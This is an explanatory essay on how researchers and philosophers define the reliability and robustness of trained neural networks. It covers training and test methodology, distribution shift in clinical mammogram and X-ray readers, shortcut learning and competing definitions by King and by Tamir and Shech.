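# Reliability and Robustness of Trained Neural Networks: What Philosophers and Researchers Mean by the Terms

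## What training, testing and deployment of a network involve

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. Engineers choose its general form, give it many cases with the right answers, and run a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs are close to those answers. People usually call a network "reliable" if, roughly, they can count on its outputs, and "robust" if those outputs remain dependable when circumstances change. Philosophers, statisticians and engineers all use both words, but they disagree about the boundary between them, and some reverse the two meanings.

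Mia is a commercial program, built from several neural networks, that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) from screening programmes. It converts each woman's four images into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a fixed threshold is a recommendation to recall her for more tests. An earlier evaluation of the maker's system, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, covered 275,900 mammograms. It reported consistent performance across makes of X-ray machine, with the system correctly clearing between 89.2% and 96.1% of women without cancer. Researchers then ran Mia on three years of stored images from the screening service of Grampian, in north-east Scotland. The service had recalled 5.0% of the 55,916 women, but *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports that Mia would have recalled 47.7%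 at its preset threshold. A recall rate that high would have made the program unusable in a clinic.

A stricter threshold lowered the recall rate and exposed a second problem. For each X-ray unit, Mia's recall rate jumped on the date the unit's software was updated. Mia recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month before the update and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it, although nobody had changed Mia itself. The first human reader's monthly rate stayed under 8% throughout.

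Mia could still tell cancers from healthy tissue. Its AUC (area under the curve) on the Grampian images was 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen woman with cancer had a 95% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without. The problem was that its threshold was in the wrong place. With separate thresholds for images from before and after the update, recalls fell to 13.0%, and Mia would have caught 277 of 303 cancers, compared with the first human reader's 261. The service later evaluated Mia in the routine screening of 10,889 women, and the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports the result.

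People describe Mia's failure in Grampian both as unreliability and as a lack of robustness. The maker's evaluation used "reliability" for how well the system would contribute across different environments, which is what went wrong in Grampian. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan begin with models that do well in training and fail in deployment, and treat this as a problem of reliability. Later they put failures on unfamiliar data under the heading "Robustness", and tie reliability more narrowly to accuracy on data like the training data. To see how these meanings differ, one needs to know what happens to a network before anyone uses it.

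### A function with adjustable numbers

A trained network is a function $f: X \to Y$ from inputs to outputs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, built networks whose input was a chest X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and whose output was a probability that the patient had pneumonia. Such a network computes its output in many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The network has millions of these weights, which are its parameters, written $\theta$. The setting of $\theta$ determines the function $f_\theta$, so training a network means searching for a good setting.

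The search needs a measure of how bad an output is. This is the loss. Zech and colleagues used a common one, the cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability the network gives to pneumonia, and $y$ is 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for the others, then

$$\ell(p, y) = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right].$$

For a patient who has pneumonia, an output of 0.9 costs 0.105 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.303, so confident mistakes are expensive. The training procedure takes a batch of X-rays, averages the loss over them, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that average. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

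$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L,$$

where $L$ is the average loss, $\nabla_\theta L$ collects its slopes with respect to the weights, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then comes the next batch, and so on through the data many times.

The loss compares outputs with labels, and labels can be wrong, so a network can match them perfectly and still misdiagnose patients. For one of the hospital systems, Zech and colleagues used a language program to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. In a check, the program found 34 of the 41 reports that people had labelled as pneumonia.

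### Training, validation and test data

Testing a function on the same data used to choose it overestimates how well it will perform on new data. The standard remedy is to split the data, using one part to choose the function and the other to test it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

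Zech and colleagues put 70% of their patients into a training set, 10% into a validation set (which they called "tune") and 20% into a test set. They used the training set to adjust the network's weights. They used the validation set for choices that the weight-adjusting procedure leaves open, such as how large the adjustments should be (the learning rate) and when to stop. They divided the learning rate by ten after any full pass through the training data that failed to lower the loss on the validation set, and ended training after three such passes. They used the test set only to evaluate the trained network.

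A test set works properly only if developers keep it out of sight while they build the network. Grote and colleagues conclude that it can be used only once, because anyone who looks at the score, changes the network and tests again is starting to choose networks by their test scores. Researchers are much less strict in practice. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) accepts that reuse appears to void the statistical guarantees, and adds that the method was always meant to let people experiment freely.

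Test data can also leak into training by accident. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a network that screens photographs of the eye for 15 diseases. Its developers had split the data by image, so photographs of the same patient could be in both the training and test sets. When they split by patient instead, one accuracy measure (macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.931 to 0.623. Much of the earlier score had come from recognising patients. The network got 64.7% right in a first trial on 68 clinic cases.

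In medicine, "validation" also refers to the testing itself. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, distinguishes three kinds. Internal validation uses held-out data from the process that produced the training data, temporal validation uses later data from the same health system, and external validation takes place at another institution. An ordinary machine-learning test set provides only internal validation.

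### What a test error is evidence of

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the inference from a test score in two formulas. The empirical error is the average over the cases $(x_i, y_i)$ in the test set $D_e$:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i, y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Here $\ell$ can be any measure of error, and need not be the loss used in training. What people want to know is the expected error,

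$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right],$$

the average over all the cases that the same source could ever produce. The "source" is a probability distribution. In a hospital it comes down to these patients, these machines and these habits of record-keeping, together with how often each kind of case turns up.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow us to infer the second quantity from the first. The test data must be independent of the network, which rules out data leakage. The cases must be drawn independently from the same distribution. There must also be enough cases. An error rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points when measured on 100 cases, and 0.3 percentage points when measured on 10,000. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that weaker conditions are sometimes enough.

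The second condition does the most to limit what a test can show. When researchers shuffle a dataset and split it in two, both parts are almost guaranteed to come from the same source and to share whatever is peculiar to that dataset. The expected error is an average over that source only. Suppose a network errs on 2% of images from machine A and 40% of images from machine B, and 95% of the dataset comes from machine A. The test error will be about 3.9%, which is an accurate estimate of the expected error for that mix of images. At a hospital that has only machine B, the same network will err on 40% of images.

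Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the drop was statistically significant. The researchers found a likely reason for it, which is that the network could use the hospital system as a clue to the diagnosis. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital system alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A separate network that the team trained to identify the hospital system from the image was correct for more than 99.9% of X-rays from each of the two.

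To test the cause directly, the team drew new training sets, some in which the two hospital systems had equal rates of pneumonia and others in which one had ten times the rate of the other. With equal rates, performance held up in Indiana. With unequal rates, scores on the original hospitals' test data rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The higher scores came from a worse way of reading X-rays, which more testing on data from the same hospitals would not have revealed. The researchers warn that other differences between the hospitals may have contributed.

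New test data can differ from the original even when researchers try to collect it in the same way. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a case in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedure. Well-known networks did about 11 to 14% worse on the new set, though their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the photographs were gathered.

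### Underfit, overfit and the generalisation gap

Two ways of going wrong show up without any change of source. Take three imaginary networks for the same X-ray task, with test data from the same source as the training data:

| Network | Error on training data | Error on test data | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 31% | 1 point |
| B | 1% | 21% | 20 points |
| C | 6% | 8% | 2 points |

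The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Network A is underfit, meaning that it has a high error even on its training data because it has not captured the pattern there. Its gap is tiny, but it does badly on new data too. Network B is overfit, meaning that it does much worse on new data from the same source than on its training data. Network C is neither. These definitions leave some room for judgement, because "high" and "much worse" have no fixed values. For example, if 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect diagnostician will show an error of 5%.

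Overfitting comes from flexibility. Grote and colleagues compare fitting a straight line to some points with fitting a polynomial of degree five, a curve that can bend several times. Moving one point hardly changes the line but can change the curve greatly. The curve can also pass exactly through any six points at different positions along the axis, even points placed at random, so a perfect fit to six points is no evidence about where a seventh will fall. Networks are far more flexible than such a curve. A network trained on pure noise will fit it very closely and fail on the next sample, although other networks fit real training data perfectly and still do well on new cases.

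The table has no results from another hospital. Network C's 8% applies to only one source, and C could fail as badly elsewhere as Mia did in Grampian.

### In use

Deployment means using the trained network, usually with its weights frozen. The cases it receives now come without correct answers, so mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. The source of those cases can also change.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. Such shifts are common, and the software update in Grampian produced one. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammogram reader on past images from 115,973 women, where it found more cancers than the first human reader did. They then ran it silently, with no effect on anyone's care, at 12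 sites in London. At the two services that ran those sites, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. The team had set its threshold on images from 2016, and the silent run took place in 2023. As with Mia, the AUC held steady (at 0.98), so whether the network failed depends on whether one judges it by its AUC or by the share of women it flagged. Kopanitsa followed four systems in clinical use whose weights and thresholds nobody changed, and none maintained its earlier performance. The decline was associated more with changes in when data arrived and what was missing from it than with changes in the patients.

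A deployed network can fail by giving no answer, as well as by giving a wrong one. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied eye screening at eleven clinics in Thailand and found that the system needed better photographs than the busy, under-equipped clinics could often take. The system had been 90% accurate in the laboratory, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, but in the clinics it could not read many of the images.

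A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training and test data but not in all relevant cases. In Zech and colleagues' study, for example, the hospital an X-ray came from predicted pneumonia. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the network get it wrong. The change is often too small for people to see.

Writers on these failures use "reliable" and "robust" in five main ways:

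- A reliable network gives similar outputs for similar inputs and is not underfit; a robust one generalises beyond its training and test data and is not overfit.
- A reliable network does well on more of the same task, and a robust one does well on new kinds of task.
- Something is robust if it stays stable, within a stated tolerance, under stated changes.
- A result is robust if several independent models or methods agree on it.
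- A network is reliable if it tends to give true outputs, so that a person has grounds for relying on it.

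## Reliable as not underfit, robust as not overfit

A well-trained neural network should be both reliable and robust, in the senses that the philosopher of physics King (2025) defines in *Deep Learning and Model Independence*. A reliable network produces similar outputs for similar inputs, which indicates that it has learned the relevant features of its training data and is not underfit. A robust network generalises to new data beyond its training and test data, and is not overfit.

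King says that philosophers dispute both words, that he does not want to enter the dispute, and that his usage is similar to that of Grote and colleagues. The resemblance is loose, because Grote and colleagues discuss overfitting under reliability. They call an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background unreliable, because it relied on the wrong features and so was prone to overfit. By King's definitions, a tendency to overfit is a lack of robustness.

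The best argument for King's pair of terms is that underfitting and overfitting are different faults with roughly opposite remedies. A developer whose network does badly on its own training data will usually try a larger network or longer training. For a network that does well on its training data but badly on new cases, King lists remedies that constrain it, such as adding penalty terms to the loss or switching off some of its units. A developer told only that a network was not "good" would not know which kind of remedy to try. Because King asks for both virtues, neither a network that has merely memorised its training data nor one that has learned nothing counts as a success.

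King has in mind the autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numbers in a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Physicists train it on particle collisions that follow the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, and then run it on new collisions. A collision that it rebuilds badly may be a sign of unknown physics. An underfit autoencoder would rebuild ordinary collisions badly too, and so raise false alarms throughout the data. An overfit one would rebuild its training collisions well but raise false alarms on new ordinary ones. Most of the training collisions are simulated, so the network also has to work on real ones. Testing it on more simulations cannot establish that it does, which is a good reason to ask for generalisation beyond the test data.

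### Stability as a bound

"Similar outputs for similar inputs" becomes exact once there is a way to measure distances between inputs and between outputs. The requirement is then

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every input $x'$ close to $x$. In words, the distance between the outputs is at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. This property is local stability. With $L = 2$, moving an input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.02. Mathematicians call a function "$L$-Lipschitz" if it obeys the bound for all pairs of inputs, near or far.

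How much this bound guarantees depends on the size of $L$. Each layer of an ordinary network can stretch distances by only a limited factor, so the whole network satisfies the bound for some $L$. But the factors multiply across layers. If each of ten layers can at most triple a distance, the network is guaranteed to satisfy the bound with $L = 3^{10} = 59{,}049$, which would still allow a change of 0.00002 in the input to move a score from 0 to 1. King's definition gives no value for $L$, so almost any network would meet it.

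The difficulty is worse for a network that answers only yes or no. If we turn a picture that it labels "yes" into one that it labels "no" in a thousand small steps, the answer must flip between one step and the next. With a million steps it still flips, but between pictures a thousand times closer together, so no finite $L$ will do. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) makes this point with a classifier that divides the input space with a flat boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) calls a Lipschitz condition "in general meaningless for discontinuous classifiers".

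This creates a problem for the reliability clause, because only a network that always gives the same answer can satisfy the bound when outputs are yes-or-no. Such a network is underfit on any task with a fair number of both kinds of case. Read strictly, the first half of King's definition therefore requires a kind of network that the second half rules out.

The solution is to require stability only away from the boundaries between classes. Most classifiers compute a score before they give an answer. Suppose the score for "pneumonia" is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and $L$ is 2. The score must fall by 0.4 before the answer can change, so the X-ray would have to move by at least 0.2. If the score is 0.51, a movement of 0.005 might be enough to change the answer.

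With several classes, the relevant quantity is the margin $m(x)$, the highest class score minus the second highest. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) describes it as wiggle room. If each score changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most twice that amount, so the predicted class stays the same for any input change smaller than $m(x)/2L$. *The Price of Robustness* replaces the Lipschitz condition with class stability, which depends only on where the boundary between classes lies and so still applies when the classifier's output jumps there.

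Even this weaker stability can conflict with fitting the data. As *Graphs for deep learning representations* points out, if two training cases lie very close together but belong to different classes, any classifier that gets both right must have a large $L$. If the two cases are 0.01 apart, a network that scores one at 0.1 and the other at 0.9 must have an $L$ of at least 80 between them. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025), which studies networks built from differential equations, warns that forcing a classifier to be contractive, so that it shrinks distances, may greatly reduce its test accuracy, and calls this trade-off inevitable.

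That claim is too strong if stability means only that answers stay the same near the data. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) proves, for a large family of data distributions, that a network can classify all its training and test data correctly and still be unstable, while a second network with the same architecture is equally accurate and stable. The weights of the two can be almost identical or very far apart. A developer therefore could not tell whether a network is stable from its accuracy or by comparing its weights with those of a stable one. There are also other distributions on which the stable network classifies everything correctly but is unstable.

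### Four models for one task

An invented task makes it easier to see what King's definitions pick out. Half the cases are "yes" and half are "no". Each case has a core cue, which matches the right answer in 90% of cases everywhere. It also has a side cue, which matches the right answer in 95% of training and test cases but in only 10% of cases in use. A cue arrives as a reading near 0 or near 1, and a model that follows the cue answers "yes" when the reading is above 0.5. Finally, each case has a unique number, like the number on a patient's file. Here is how often four models are right:

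| Model | Training | Test | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Looks up the stored answer for a training case's number, and guesses for any other number | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the side cue | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Follows the core cue | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model that always answers "yes" is as stable as possible. Its outputs never differ, so it obeys the bound with $L = 0$. But it is wrong about half its training cases, so it is badly underfit. The lookup table makes no training errors, so it is not underfit, but it is unstable because it can give opposite answers to two cases with identical cues and neighbouring numbers. Each model satisfies only one half of King's definition of reliability.

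Real networks can resemble the lookup table. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how a network may fit its training data by giving particular training inputs their own internal states, yet fail to preserve the relations that matter when the inputs vary systematically.

King could reply that he calls stability only an "indication" of learning. A network that has learned a smooth pattern will often be stable, so stability is some evidence that a network has learned one. But the model that always answers "yes" would also be stable. To rule it out, a developer has to check the training error, which is enough on its own to show whether a network is underfit.

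The definition of robust as not overfit fails in a similar way. The side-cue model has no generalisation gap, so by the usual definition it is not overfit, yet it is wrong in about 90% of cases in use. If the two cues err independently, no rule based on them can beat its 95% accuracy on data from the same source as the training data. In that data, the side cue alone is right in 9.5% of cases and the core cue alone in 4.5%, so when the cues disagree, the side cue is more likely to be right. A developer who chose the model with the best test score would therefore choose the side-cue model over the core-cue model, and neither the training error nor the test error would give a reason not to.

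A gap can also be harmless. Suppose the lookup table follows the core cue when given a new number, instead of guessing. It then scores 100% in training, 90% on the test and 90% in use. Its ten-point gap makes it look more overfit than the side-cue model, but in use it does as well as the core-cue model.

The problem is that "new data beyond the training and test data" is ambiguous. If it means further cases from the same source, a model that is not overfit will generalise to them, but the side-cue model will too, and so counts as robust. If it means cases from other sources, the side-cue model correctly counts as not robust, but the absence of overfitting no longer guarantees robustness.

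A defender of these definitions could broaden "overfit", as people do, to cover a network that has fitted the peculiarities of its data source, as the wolf classifier fitted the snow. But the generalisation gap doesn't measure this broader kind of overfitting, because the test data has the same peculiarities.

### The Clever Hans problem

The side-cue model's failure is an example of the Clever Hans problem, which Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes as the tendency of deep networks to exploit features that do not generalise beyond the training and test sets, or at least not to all relevant data. Hans was a horse who seemed to count and do arithmetic with his hoof, but a closer analysis revealed that he was watching his trainer for subtle clues. Testing him on more sums with the same trainer would not have exposed this, because he could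 have kept using the clues to answer correctly.

King's robustness clause uses nearly the same words as Boge's description, and this is the kind of failure it is best suited to catch, provided that "beyond" means beyond the source. The pneumonia network that could use the hospital system as a clue to the diagnosis is a medical example. (Boge's title refers to the reverse problem, in which a network succeeds through features that generalise well but that no human can recognise.)

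Boge notes that researchers sometimes use adversarial examples to expose Clever Hans behaviour. In a famous case, the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a picture of a panda. After researchers added a little carefully chosen noise, it labelled the picture a gibbon, with more confidence than before. Boge reasons that if noise people can hardly see changes the label, the network must have relied on features other than those people use to recognise pandas.

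This failure is hard to classify under King's definitions. The network gave very different answers to two almost identical pictures, which is unreliability in King's sense, although the mistake does not indicate that the network was underfit. Boge attributes the failure to the network's dependence on features that do not generalise to all relevant data, which is a lack of robustness in King's sense. One altered picture is therefore evidence against both reliability and robustness, and it does not help a developer decide whether to correct for underfitting or overfitting.

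King describes a cautionary case from particle physics, the LHC Olympics, a competition in which 18 methods searched for hidden signals in three sets of collision data. On the first set, about half the methods found the right signal within a reasonable range. The second set contained no signal, but many methods reported one. On the third, no method identified the signal correctly until the organisers revealed the answer, and only some did afterwards. The methods that relied more on labelled examples did well when the signal was known, and worse when it was hidden or differed from the expected signal. King still sees grounds for optimism, because networks tested on some kinds of new signal have gone on to flag others. This is evidence of generalisation, but only to the further kinds of signal that physicists thought to simulate.

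An encouraging result that King cites looks weaker after a later experiment. Farina and colleagues used an autoencoder to pick out unusual jets, the cone-shaped sprays of particles that quarks leave in a detector, and improved the ratio of signal to background almost sixfold. The unusual jets included those from top quarks. Boge and de Regt report in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* that when Finke and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder on top-quark jets and used it to flag the more ordinary ones, it did worse than picking at random. Top-quark jets have more structure, so the original autoencoder may have flagged them only because it had learned to rebuild simple images and failed on complicated ones.

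When Boge and de Regt conclude that the method is not robust, they mean that its success depends on the type of data and the choice of loss function, not that a network was overfit. Finke and colleagues had trained a new network for the reversed task, so the failure was not one network's failure to generalise. King's definition applies to trained networks, so it does not directly cover this failure.

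Autoencoders also provide a simple counterexample to King's two definitions taken together. Boge and de Regt point out that, without the narrow middle layer, a sufficiently rich network could learn to copy any image. A network that copies every input exactly satisfies the stability bound with $L = 1$, has no training error or generalisation gap, and reconstructs data from any source. It meets every clause of King's definitions of reliability and robustness, but it is useless for detecting anomalies because it reconstructs them as well as everything else. The definitions have to concern errors in the task people want done, here flagging unusual events, and the training loss may measure something else.

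### Repairing the definitions

The best repair keeps King's two words but makes each of them a pair of separate conditions, with neither condition standing in for the other:

- A network is reliable if it makes few errors on its training data and if, for most cases, no change to the input below a stated size alters its answer.
- A network is robust if its accuracy falls by no more than a stated amount when it moves from its training data to new data from the same source, and by no more than a stated amount when it moves on to other named sources.

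"Errors" and "accuracy" here refer to the job the network is for. With a limit of five percentage points on each fall in accuracy, and with an error rate of 10% counting as low, the four models come out as follows:

| Model | Reliable in the repaired sense | Robust in the repaired sense |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | No: wrong about half its training cases | Yes |
| Lookup table | No: neighbouring cases can get opposite answers | No: falls 50 points on the test |
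| Side cue | Yes | No: falls 85 points in use |
| Core cue | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts preserve the attractive part of King's proposal. The model that has learned nothing is not reliable, the model that has learned the wrong thing is not robust, and only the core-cue model is both reliable and robust. The model that has learned nothing counts as robust because it keeps what little accuracy it has. That may seem odd for a model that is right half the time, but it is still not reliable.

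The lookup table that falls back on the core cue is a harder case. It does as well as the core-cue model on new cases from either source, but it fails the robustness test because of its ten-point gap. Dropping the limit on the gap would solve this problem, but the definition would then no longer include "not overfit", which is half of what made King's pair distinctive.

The repair also makes the pair of definitions less simple. A developer can detect underfitting and overfitting from two error rates, which any training run produces. But someone who knows where the network will be used has to decide how large a change to allow for, which other sources to name and how far accuracy may fall.

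## Reliable on more of the same task, robust on new kinds of task

In *Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation*, the philosophers Tamir and Shech (2023) define reliability as success on more instances of the same type of task, and robustness as success on a related but new type of task. Their example is a child who can name every cat in the neighbourhood but may have memorised them. If the child reliably recognises new house cats too, it seems more likely that the child understands how to identify cats. The evidence is stronger still if the child's ability is robust enough to pick out cats in cartoons or see that a lion is a kind of cat.

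This distinction differs from King's, which depends on how well a network fits its data. Tamir and Shech count an overfit network as unreliable, whereas King counts it as not robust.

### Where the pair comes from

Tamir and Shech took the two abilities from philosophical theories of understanding, many of which tie understanding to what a person can do. De Regt, for example, sees scientific understanding as the ability to perform a difficult task rather than knowledge of the answer to a difficult question.

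Tamir and Shech draw on two accounts of understanding for their notion of reliability. De Regt and Gijsbers hold that a theory or model gives understanding only if it is effective, meaning that scientists who use it achieve scientific success reliably. Newman holds that people understand a theory if and only if they can reliably use its principles to solve qualitative problems relevant to it.

For robustness, they turn to Hills and Wilkenfeld. Hills argues that understanding why something is so includes being able to draw the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case. For instance, someone who understands why a steel bridge has gaps between its sections should be able to work out what hot weather does to a railway track. Wilkenfeld also requires being able to apply what one has learned to new cases.

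These accounts support the general idea, but they do not separate reliability from robustness where Tamir and Shech do. Hills contrasts understanding with knowledge. A person can know a fact from being told it and still be unable to judge any new case. But a house cat that the child has never met is already a new case, even though it resembles the earlier cats. A child who recognises it seems to pass Hills's test while showing only what Tamir and Shech call reliability. Newman's condition overlaps with robustness, because the problems relevant to one theory can be of very different types. Newton's mechanics, for example, covers both pendulums and planets.

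The theories of understanding therefore provide a scale of increasing novelty, and Tamir and Shech need another reason to divide it at a particular point. They look for that reason in how engineers test and reuse networks.

### How to measure the two abilities

Tamir and Shech call a network reliable to the extent that it has low error on both training and test data, with a small gap between the two. The test data must come from the same sampling process as the training data. The network only has to deal with inputs that this process could produce, which for images are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, for example, has 4,096 brightness values, and most combinations of values are noise that does not depict anything.

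This makes reliability easy to measure, but also narrow. The invented model that followed a side cue is reliable by this standard, even though its accuracy was 95% in training and testing and 10% in use. Tamir and Shech's informal idea of reliability is wider than their measure of it. They treat a weakness to adversarial examples as a failure of reliability, or possibly of another factor, the use of relevant information. But the original sampling process would not have produced the doctored panda picture, so an ordinary test error would not count the model's mistake on it.

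Their measure of robustness comes from transfer learning, in which engineers train a network for one task and reuse much of it for another. For example, they may train it to guess missing words in a text and then adapt it to translate. Each inner layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called a representation, and the layers that both tasks share form a common core. The core is more robust the less further training it needs for the new task, and most robust if it needs none.

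Tamir and Shech give no formula for this, but one is easy to supply. Let $n_{\text{new}}(\varepsilon)$ be the number of labelled examples that a fresh network needs to bring its error on the new task down to $\varepsilon$, and let $n_{\text{core}}(\varepsilon)$ be the number needed with the reused core. The saving is

$$s(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{core}}(\varepsilon)}{n_{\text{new}}(\varepsilon)}.$$

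If a fresh network needs 10,000 labelled X-rays and the reused core needs 500, the saving $s$ is 0.95. The saving is 1 if the core needs no new examples, and negative if it needs more than a fresh network would. It depends on the new task and on the error one is willing to accept, so a network has a separate degree of robustness for each combination of the two. A developer who reports a single figure has chosen one of these combinations.

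### Relevant information and good structure

Reliable and robust performance is the first of three factors that Tamir and Shech take from the literature on understanding. The other two concern what happens inside the network and help explain how it could perform well.

The second factor is that the network represents the information relevant to the task, and only that. A child should not lose track of a cat because it is sitting on a worktop or wearing a new collar. To make this precise, Tamir and Shech use the information bottleneck, a formula that rewards a representation $h$ for keeping what it needs from the input $x$ to predict the answer $y$ and for discarding the rest. Training looks for a representation that makes

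$$H(y \mid h) + \beta\, I(x; h)$$

as small as possible. Here $H(y \mid h)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once $h$ is known, $I(x;h)$ is the amount of information that $h$ carries about the input, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Achille and Soatto proved that reducing $I(x;h)$ makes a representation less sensitive to nuisances, which are features of the input that carry no information about the answer. The angle of a photograph is a typical nuisance.

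The third factor is good structure. Tamir and Shech compare two drivers, one who has memorised a list of directions for every journey across a city and one who has learned the map. The map takes less memory, because journeys that overlap share the same roads. The driver with the map can also find another route when a road is closed. Networks can learn similar structure. When researchers trained networks to generate pictures of chairs, some of the numbers in the representation came to control separate properties, such as the size of the chair or the style of its legs. In a companion paper, *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* (2023), Shech and Tamir argue that studying such inner layers can also improve people's understanding of the phenomenon, which is a separate question from whether the network understands it.

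Both factors should support performance. A network that ignores collars and sofas will do better on further house cats, and one that has separated shape from colour and texture has a better chance with cartoons. But relevance supports reliability more than robustness, because it depends on the data source. In the pneumonia study, the disease was far more common at one hospital system than at the other. The hospital is therefore highly informative about the diagnosis, so it is not a nuisance by the definition above. A representation scores better on the formula if it keeps track of the hospital, unless the rest of the X-ray already determines the diagnosis. A network could therefore do very well on relevance in this sense and still fail on X-rays from Indiana.

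### Evidence of understanding

Tamir and Shech call the three factors indicative of understanding, not constitutive of it. An indicative factor is evidence of understanding, and other evidence can outweigh it. A constitutive factor would be part of what understanding is, so a system without it would lack understanding by definition.

This choice lets Tamir and Shech stay neutral between rival theories and on whether understanding requires a mind. They do not claim that any existing network understands anything, but they can still compare systems. One example is a gate that should open only for cats. A sensor tuned to a cat's body heat would also open it for a small dog, while a network trained on pictures of cats might keep it shut. If the network's inner layers also separate the features of cats from those of dogs, Tamir and Shech would place it closer than the sensor to a human gatekeeper's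 understanding.

In exchange, they owe a reason to think that the factors appear more often with understanding than without it. If $U$ is the claim that a system understands and $E$ is its success on a new task, then by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(\text{not } U \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid \text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)}.$$

Recognising cartoon cats can be good evidence that a child understands what cats are but poor evidence that a network trained on millions of cartoons does, because no child can memorise millions of pictures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of children who understand what cats are can recognise cartoon cats, and that only 10% of other children can. Success then multiplies the odds that a child understands by 9. If the network has a 90% chance of success when it understands and an 80% chance when it does not, success multiplies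 the odds by only about 1.1.

This objection weakens the inference from reliability and robustness to understanding, and makes the two inner factors more important to the argument than they first appear. It does not challenge reliability and robustness as descriptions of what a network can do.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats reliable prediction as constitutive of understanding. A system understands some property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target and supports reliable prediction. Understanding also comes in degrees here, from none in a system that has only memorised its data to a lot in one with a compact model that works under many conditions. Good predictions are therefore necessary but not enough, since the system also needs the internal model.

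### What makes a task new

Tamir and Shech's account is weakest where it separates another instance of a task from a new type of task. They offer one sufficient condition for a new type, that the new data follow a different underlying distribution, either because someone collected them by a substantively different process or because they include new variables, such as new labels. Sorting the same photographs by breed instead of by species would count, because the labels would be different. Tamir and Shech accept that the boundary may be imprecise and vary from case to case.

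A software update to the X-ray units changed the distribution of the images read by Mia, the mammogram reader. If that is enough to make a new type of task, Mia was doing a different type of task the day after the update, which is an odd result because it was looking for breast cancer in mammograms on both days. Tamir and Shech could reply that the update was not a "substantively" different process. But then a difference in distribution is not enough to make a task new, and people have to judge which differences are substantive.

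Tamir and Shech count both success on a new distribution and needing little further training as robustness, but this case also shows that a network can have one without the other. Mia performed badly on the new images at its preset threshold, so it was not robust in the first sense. It was fairly robust in the second, because setting separate thresholds for images from before and after the update removed most of the excess recalls without changing the network's weights. A clinic would care about performance on the new images until someone noticed the problem, and then about how much further training the network needed.

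A different way to tell tasks apart comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a set of small puzzle games for testing AI systems. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers wanted every game to be new, so they compared the programs that would solve them. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be separate programs that solve games A and B, and let $p_{AB}$ be one program that solves both. The designers regarded two games as probably too similar if they could find a joint program with

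$$|p_{AB}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|p_A| + |p_B|\right),$$

where the bars stand for length. If each separate program has 1,000 lines, a joint program of 900 lines marks the games as too similar.

This test is based on what it takes to solve a task, which is closer to what people mean by a "type of task" than the data distribution is. If a designer changes only a game's colours, the distribution of its images changes completely, but almost the same program solves it.

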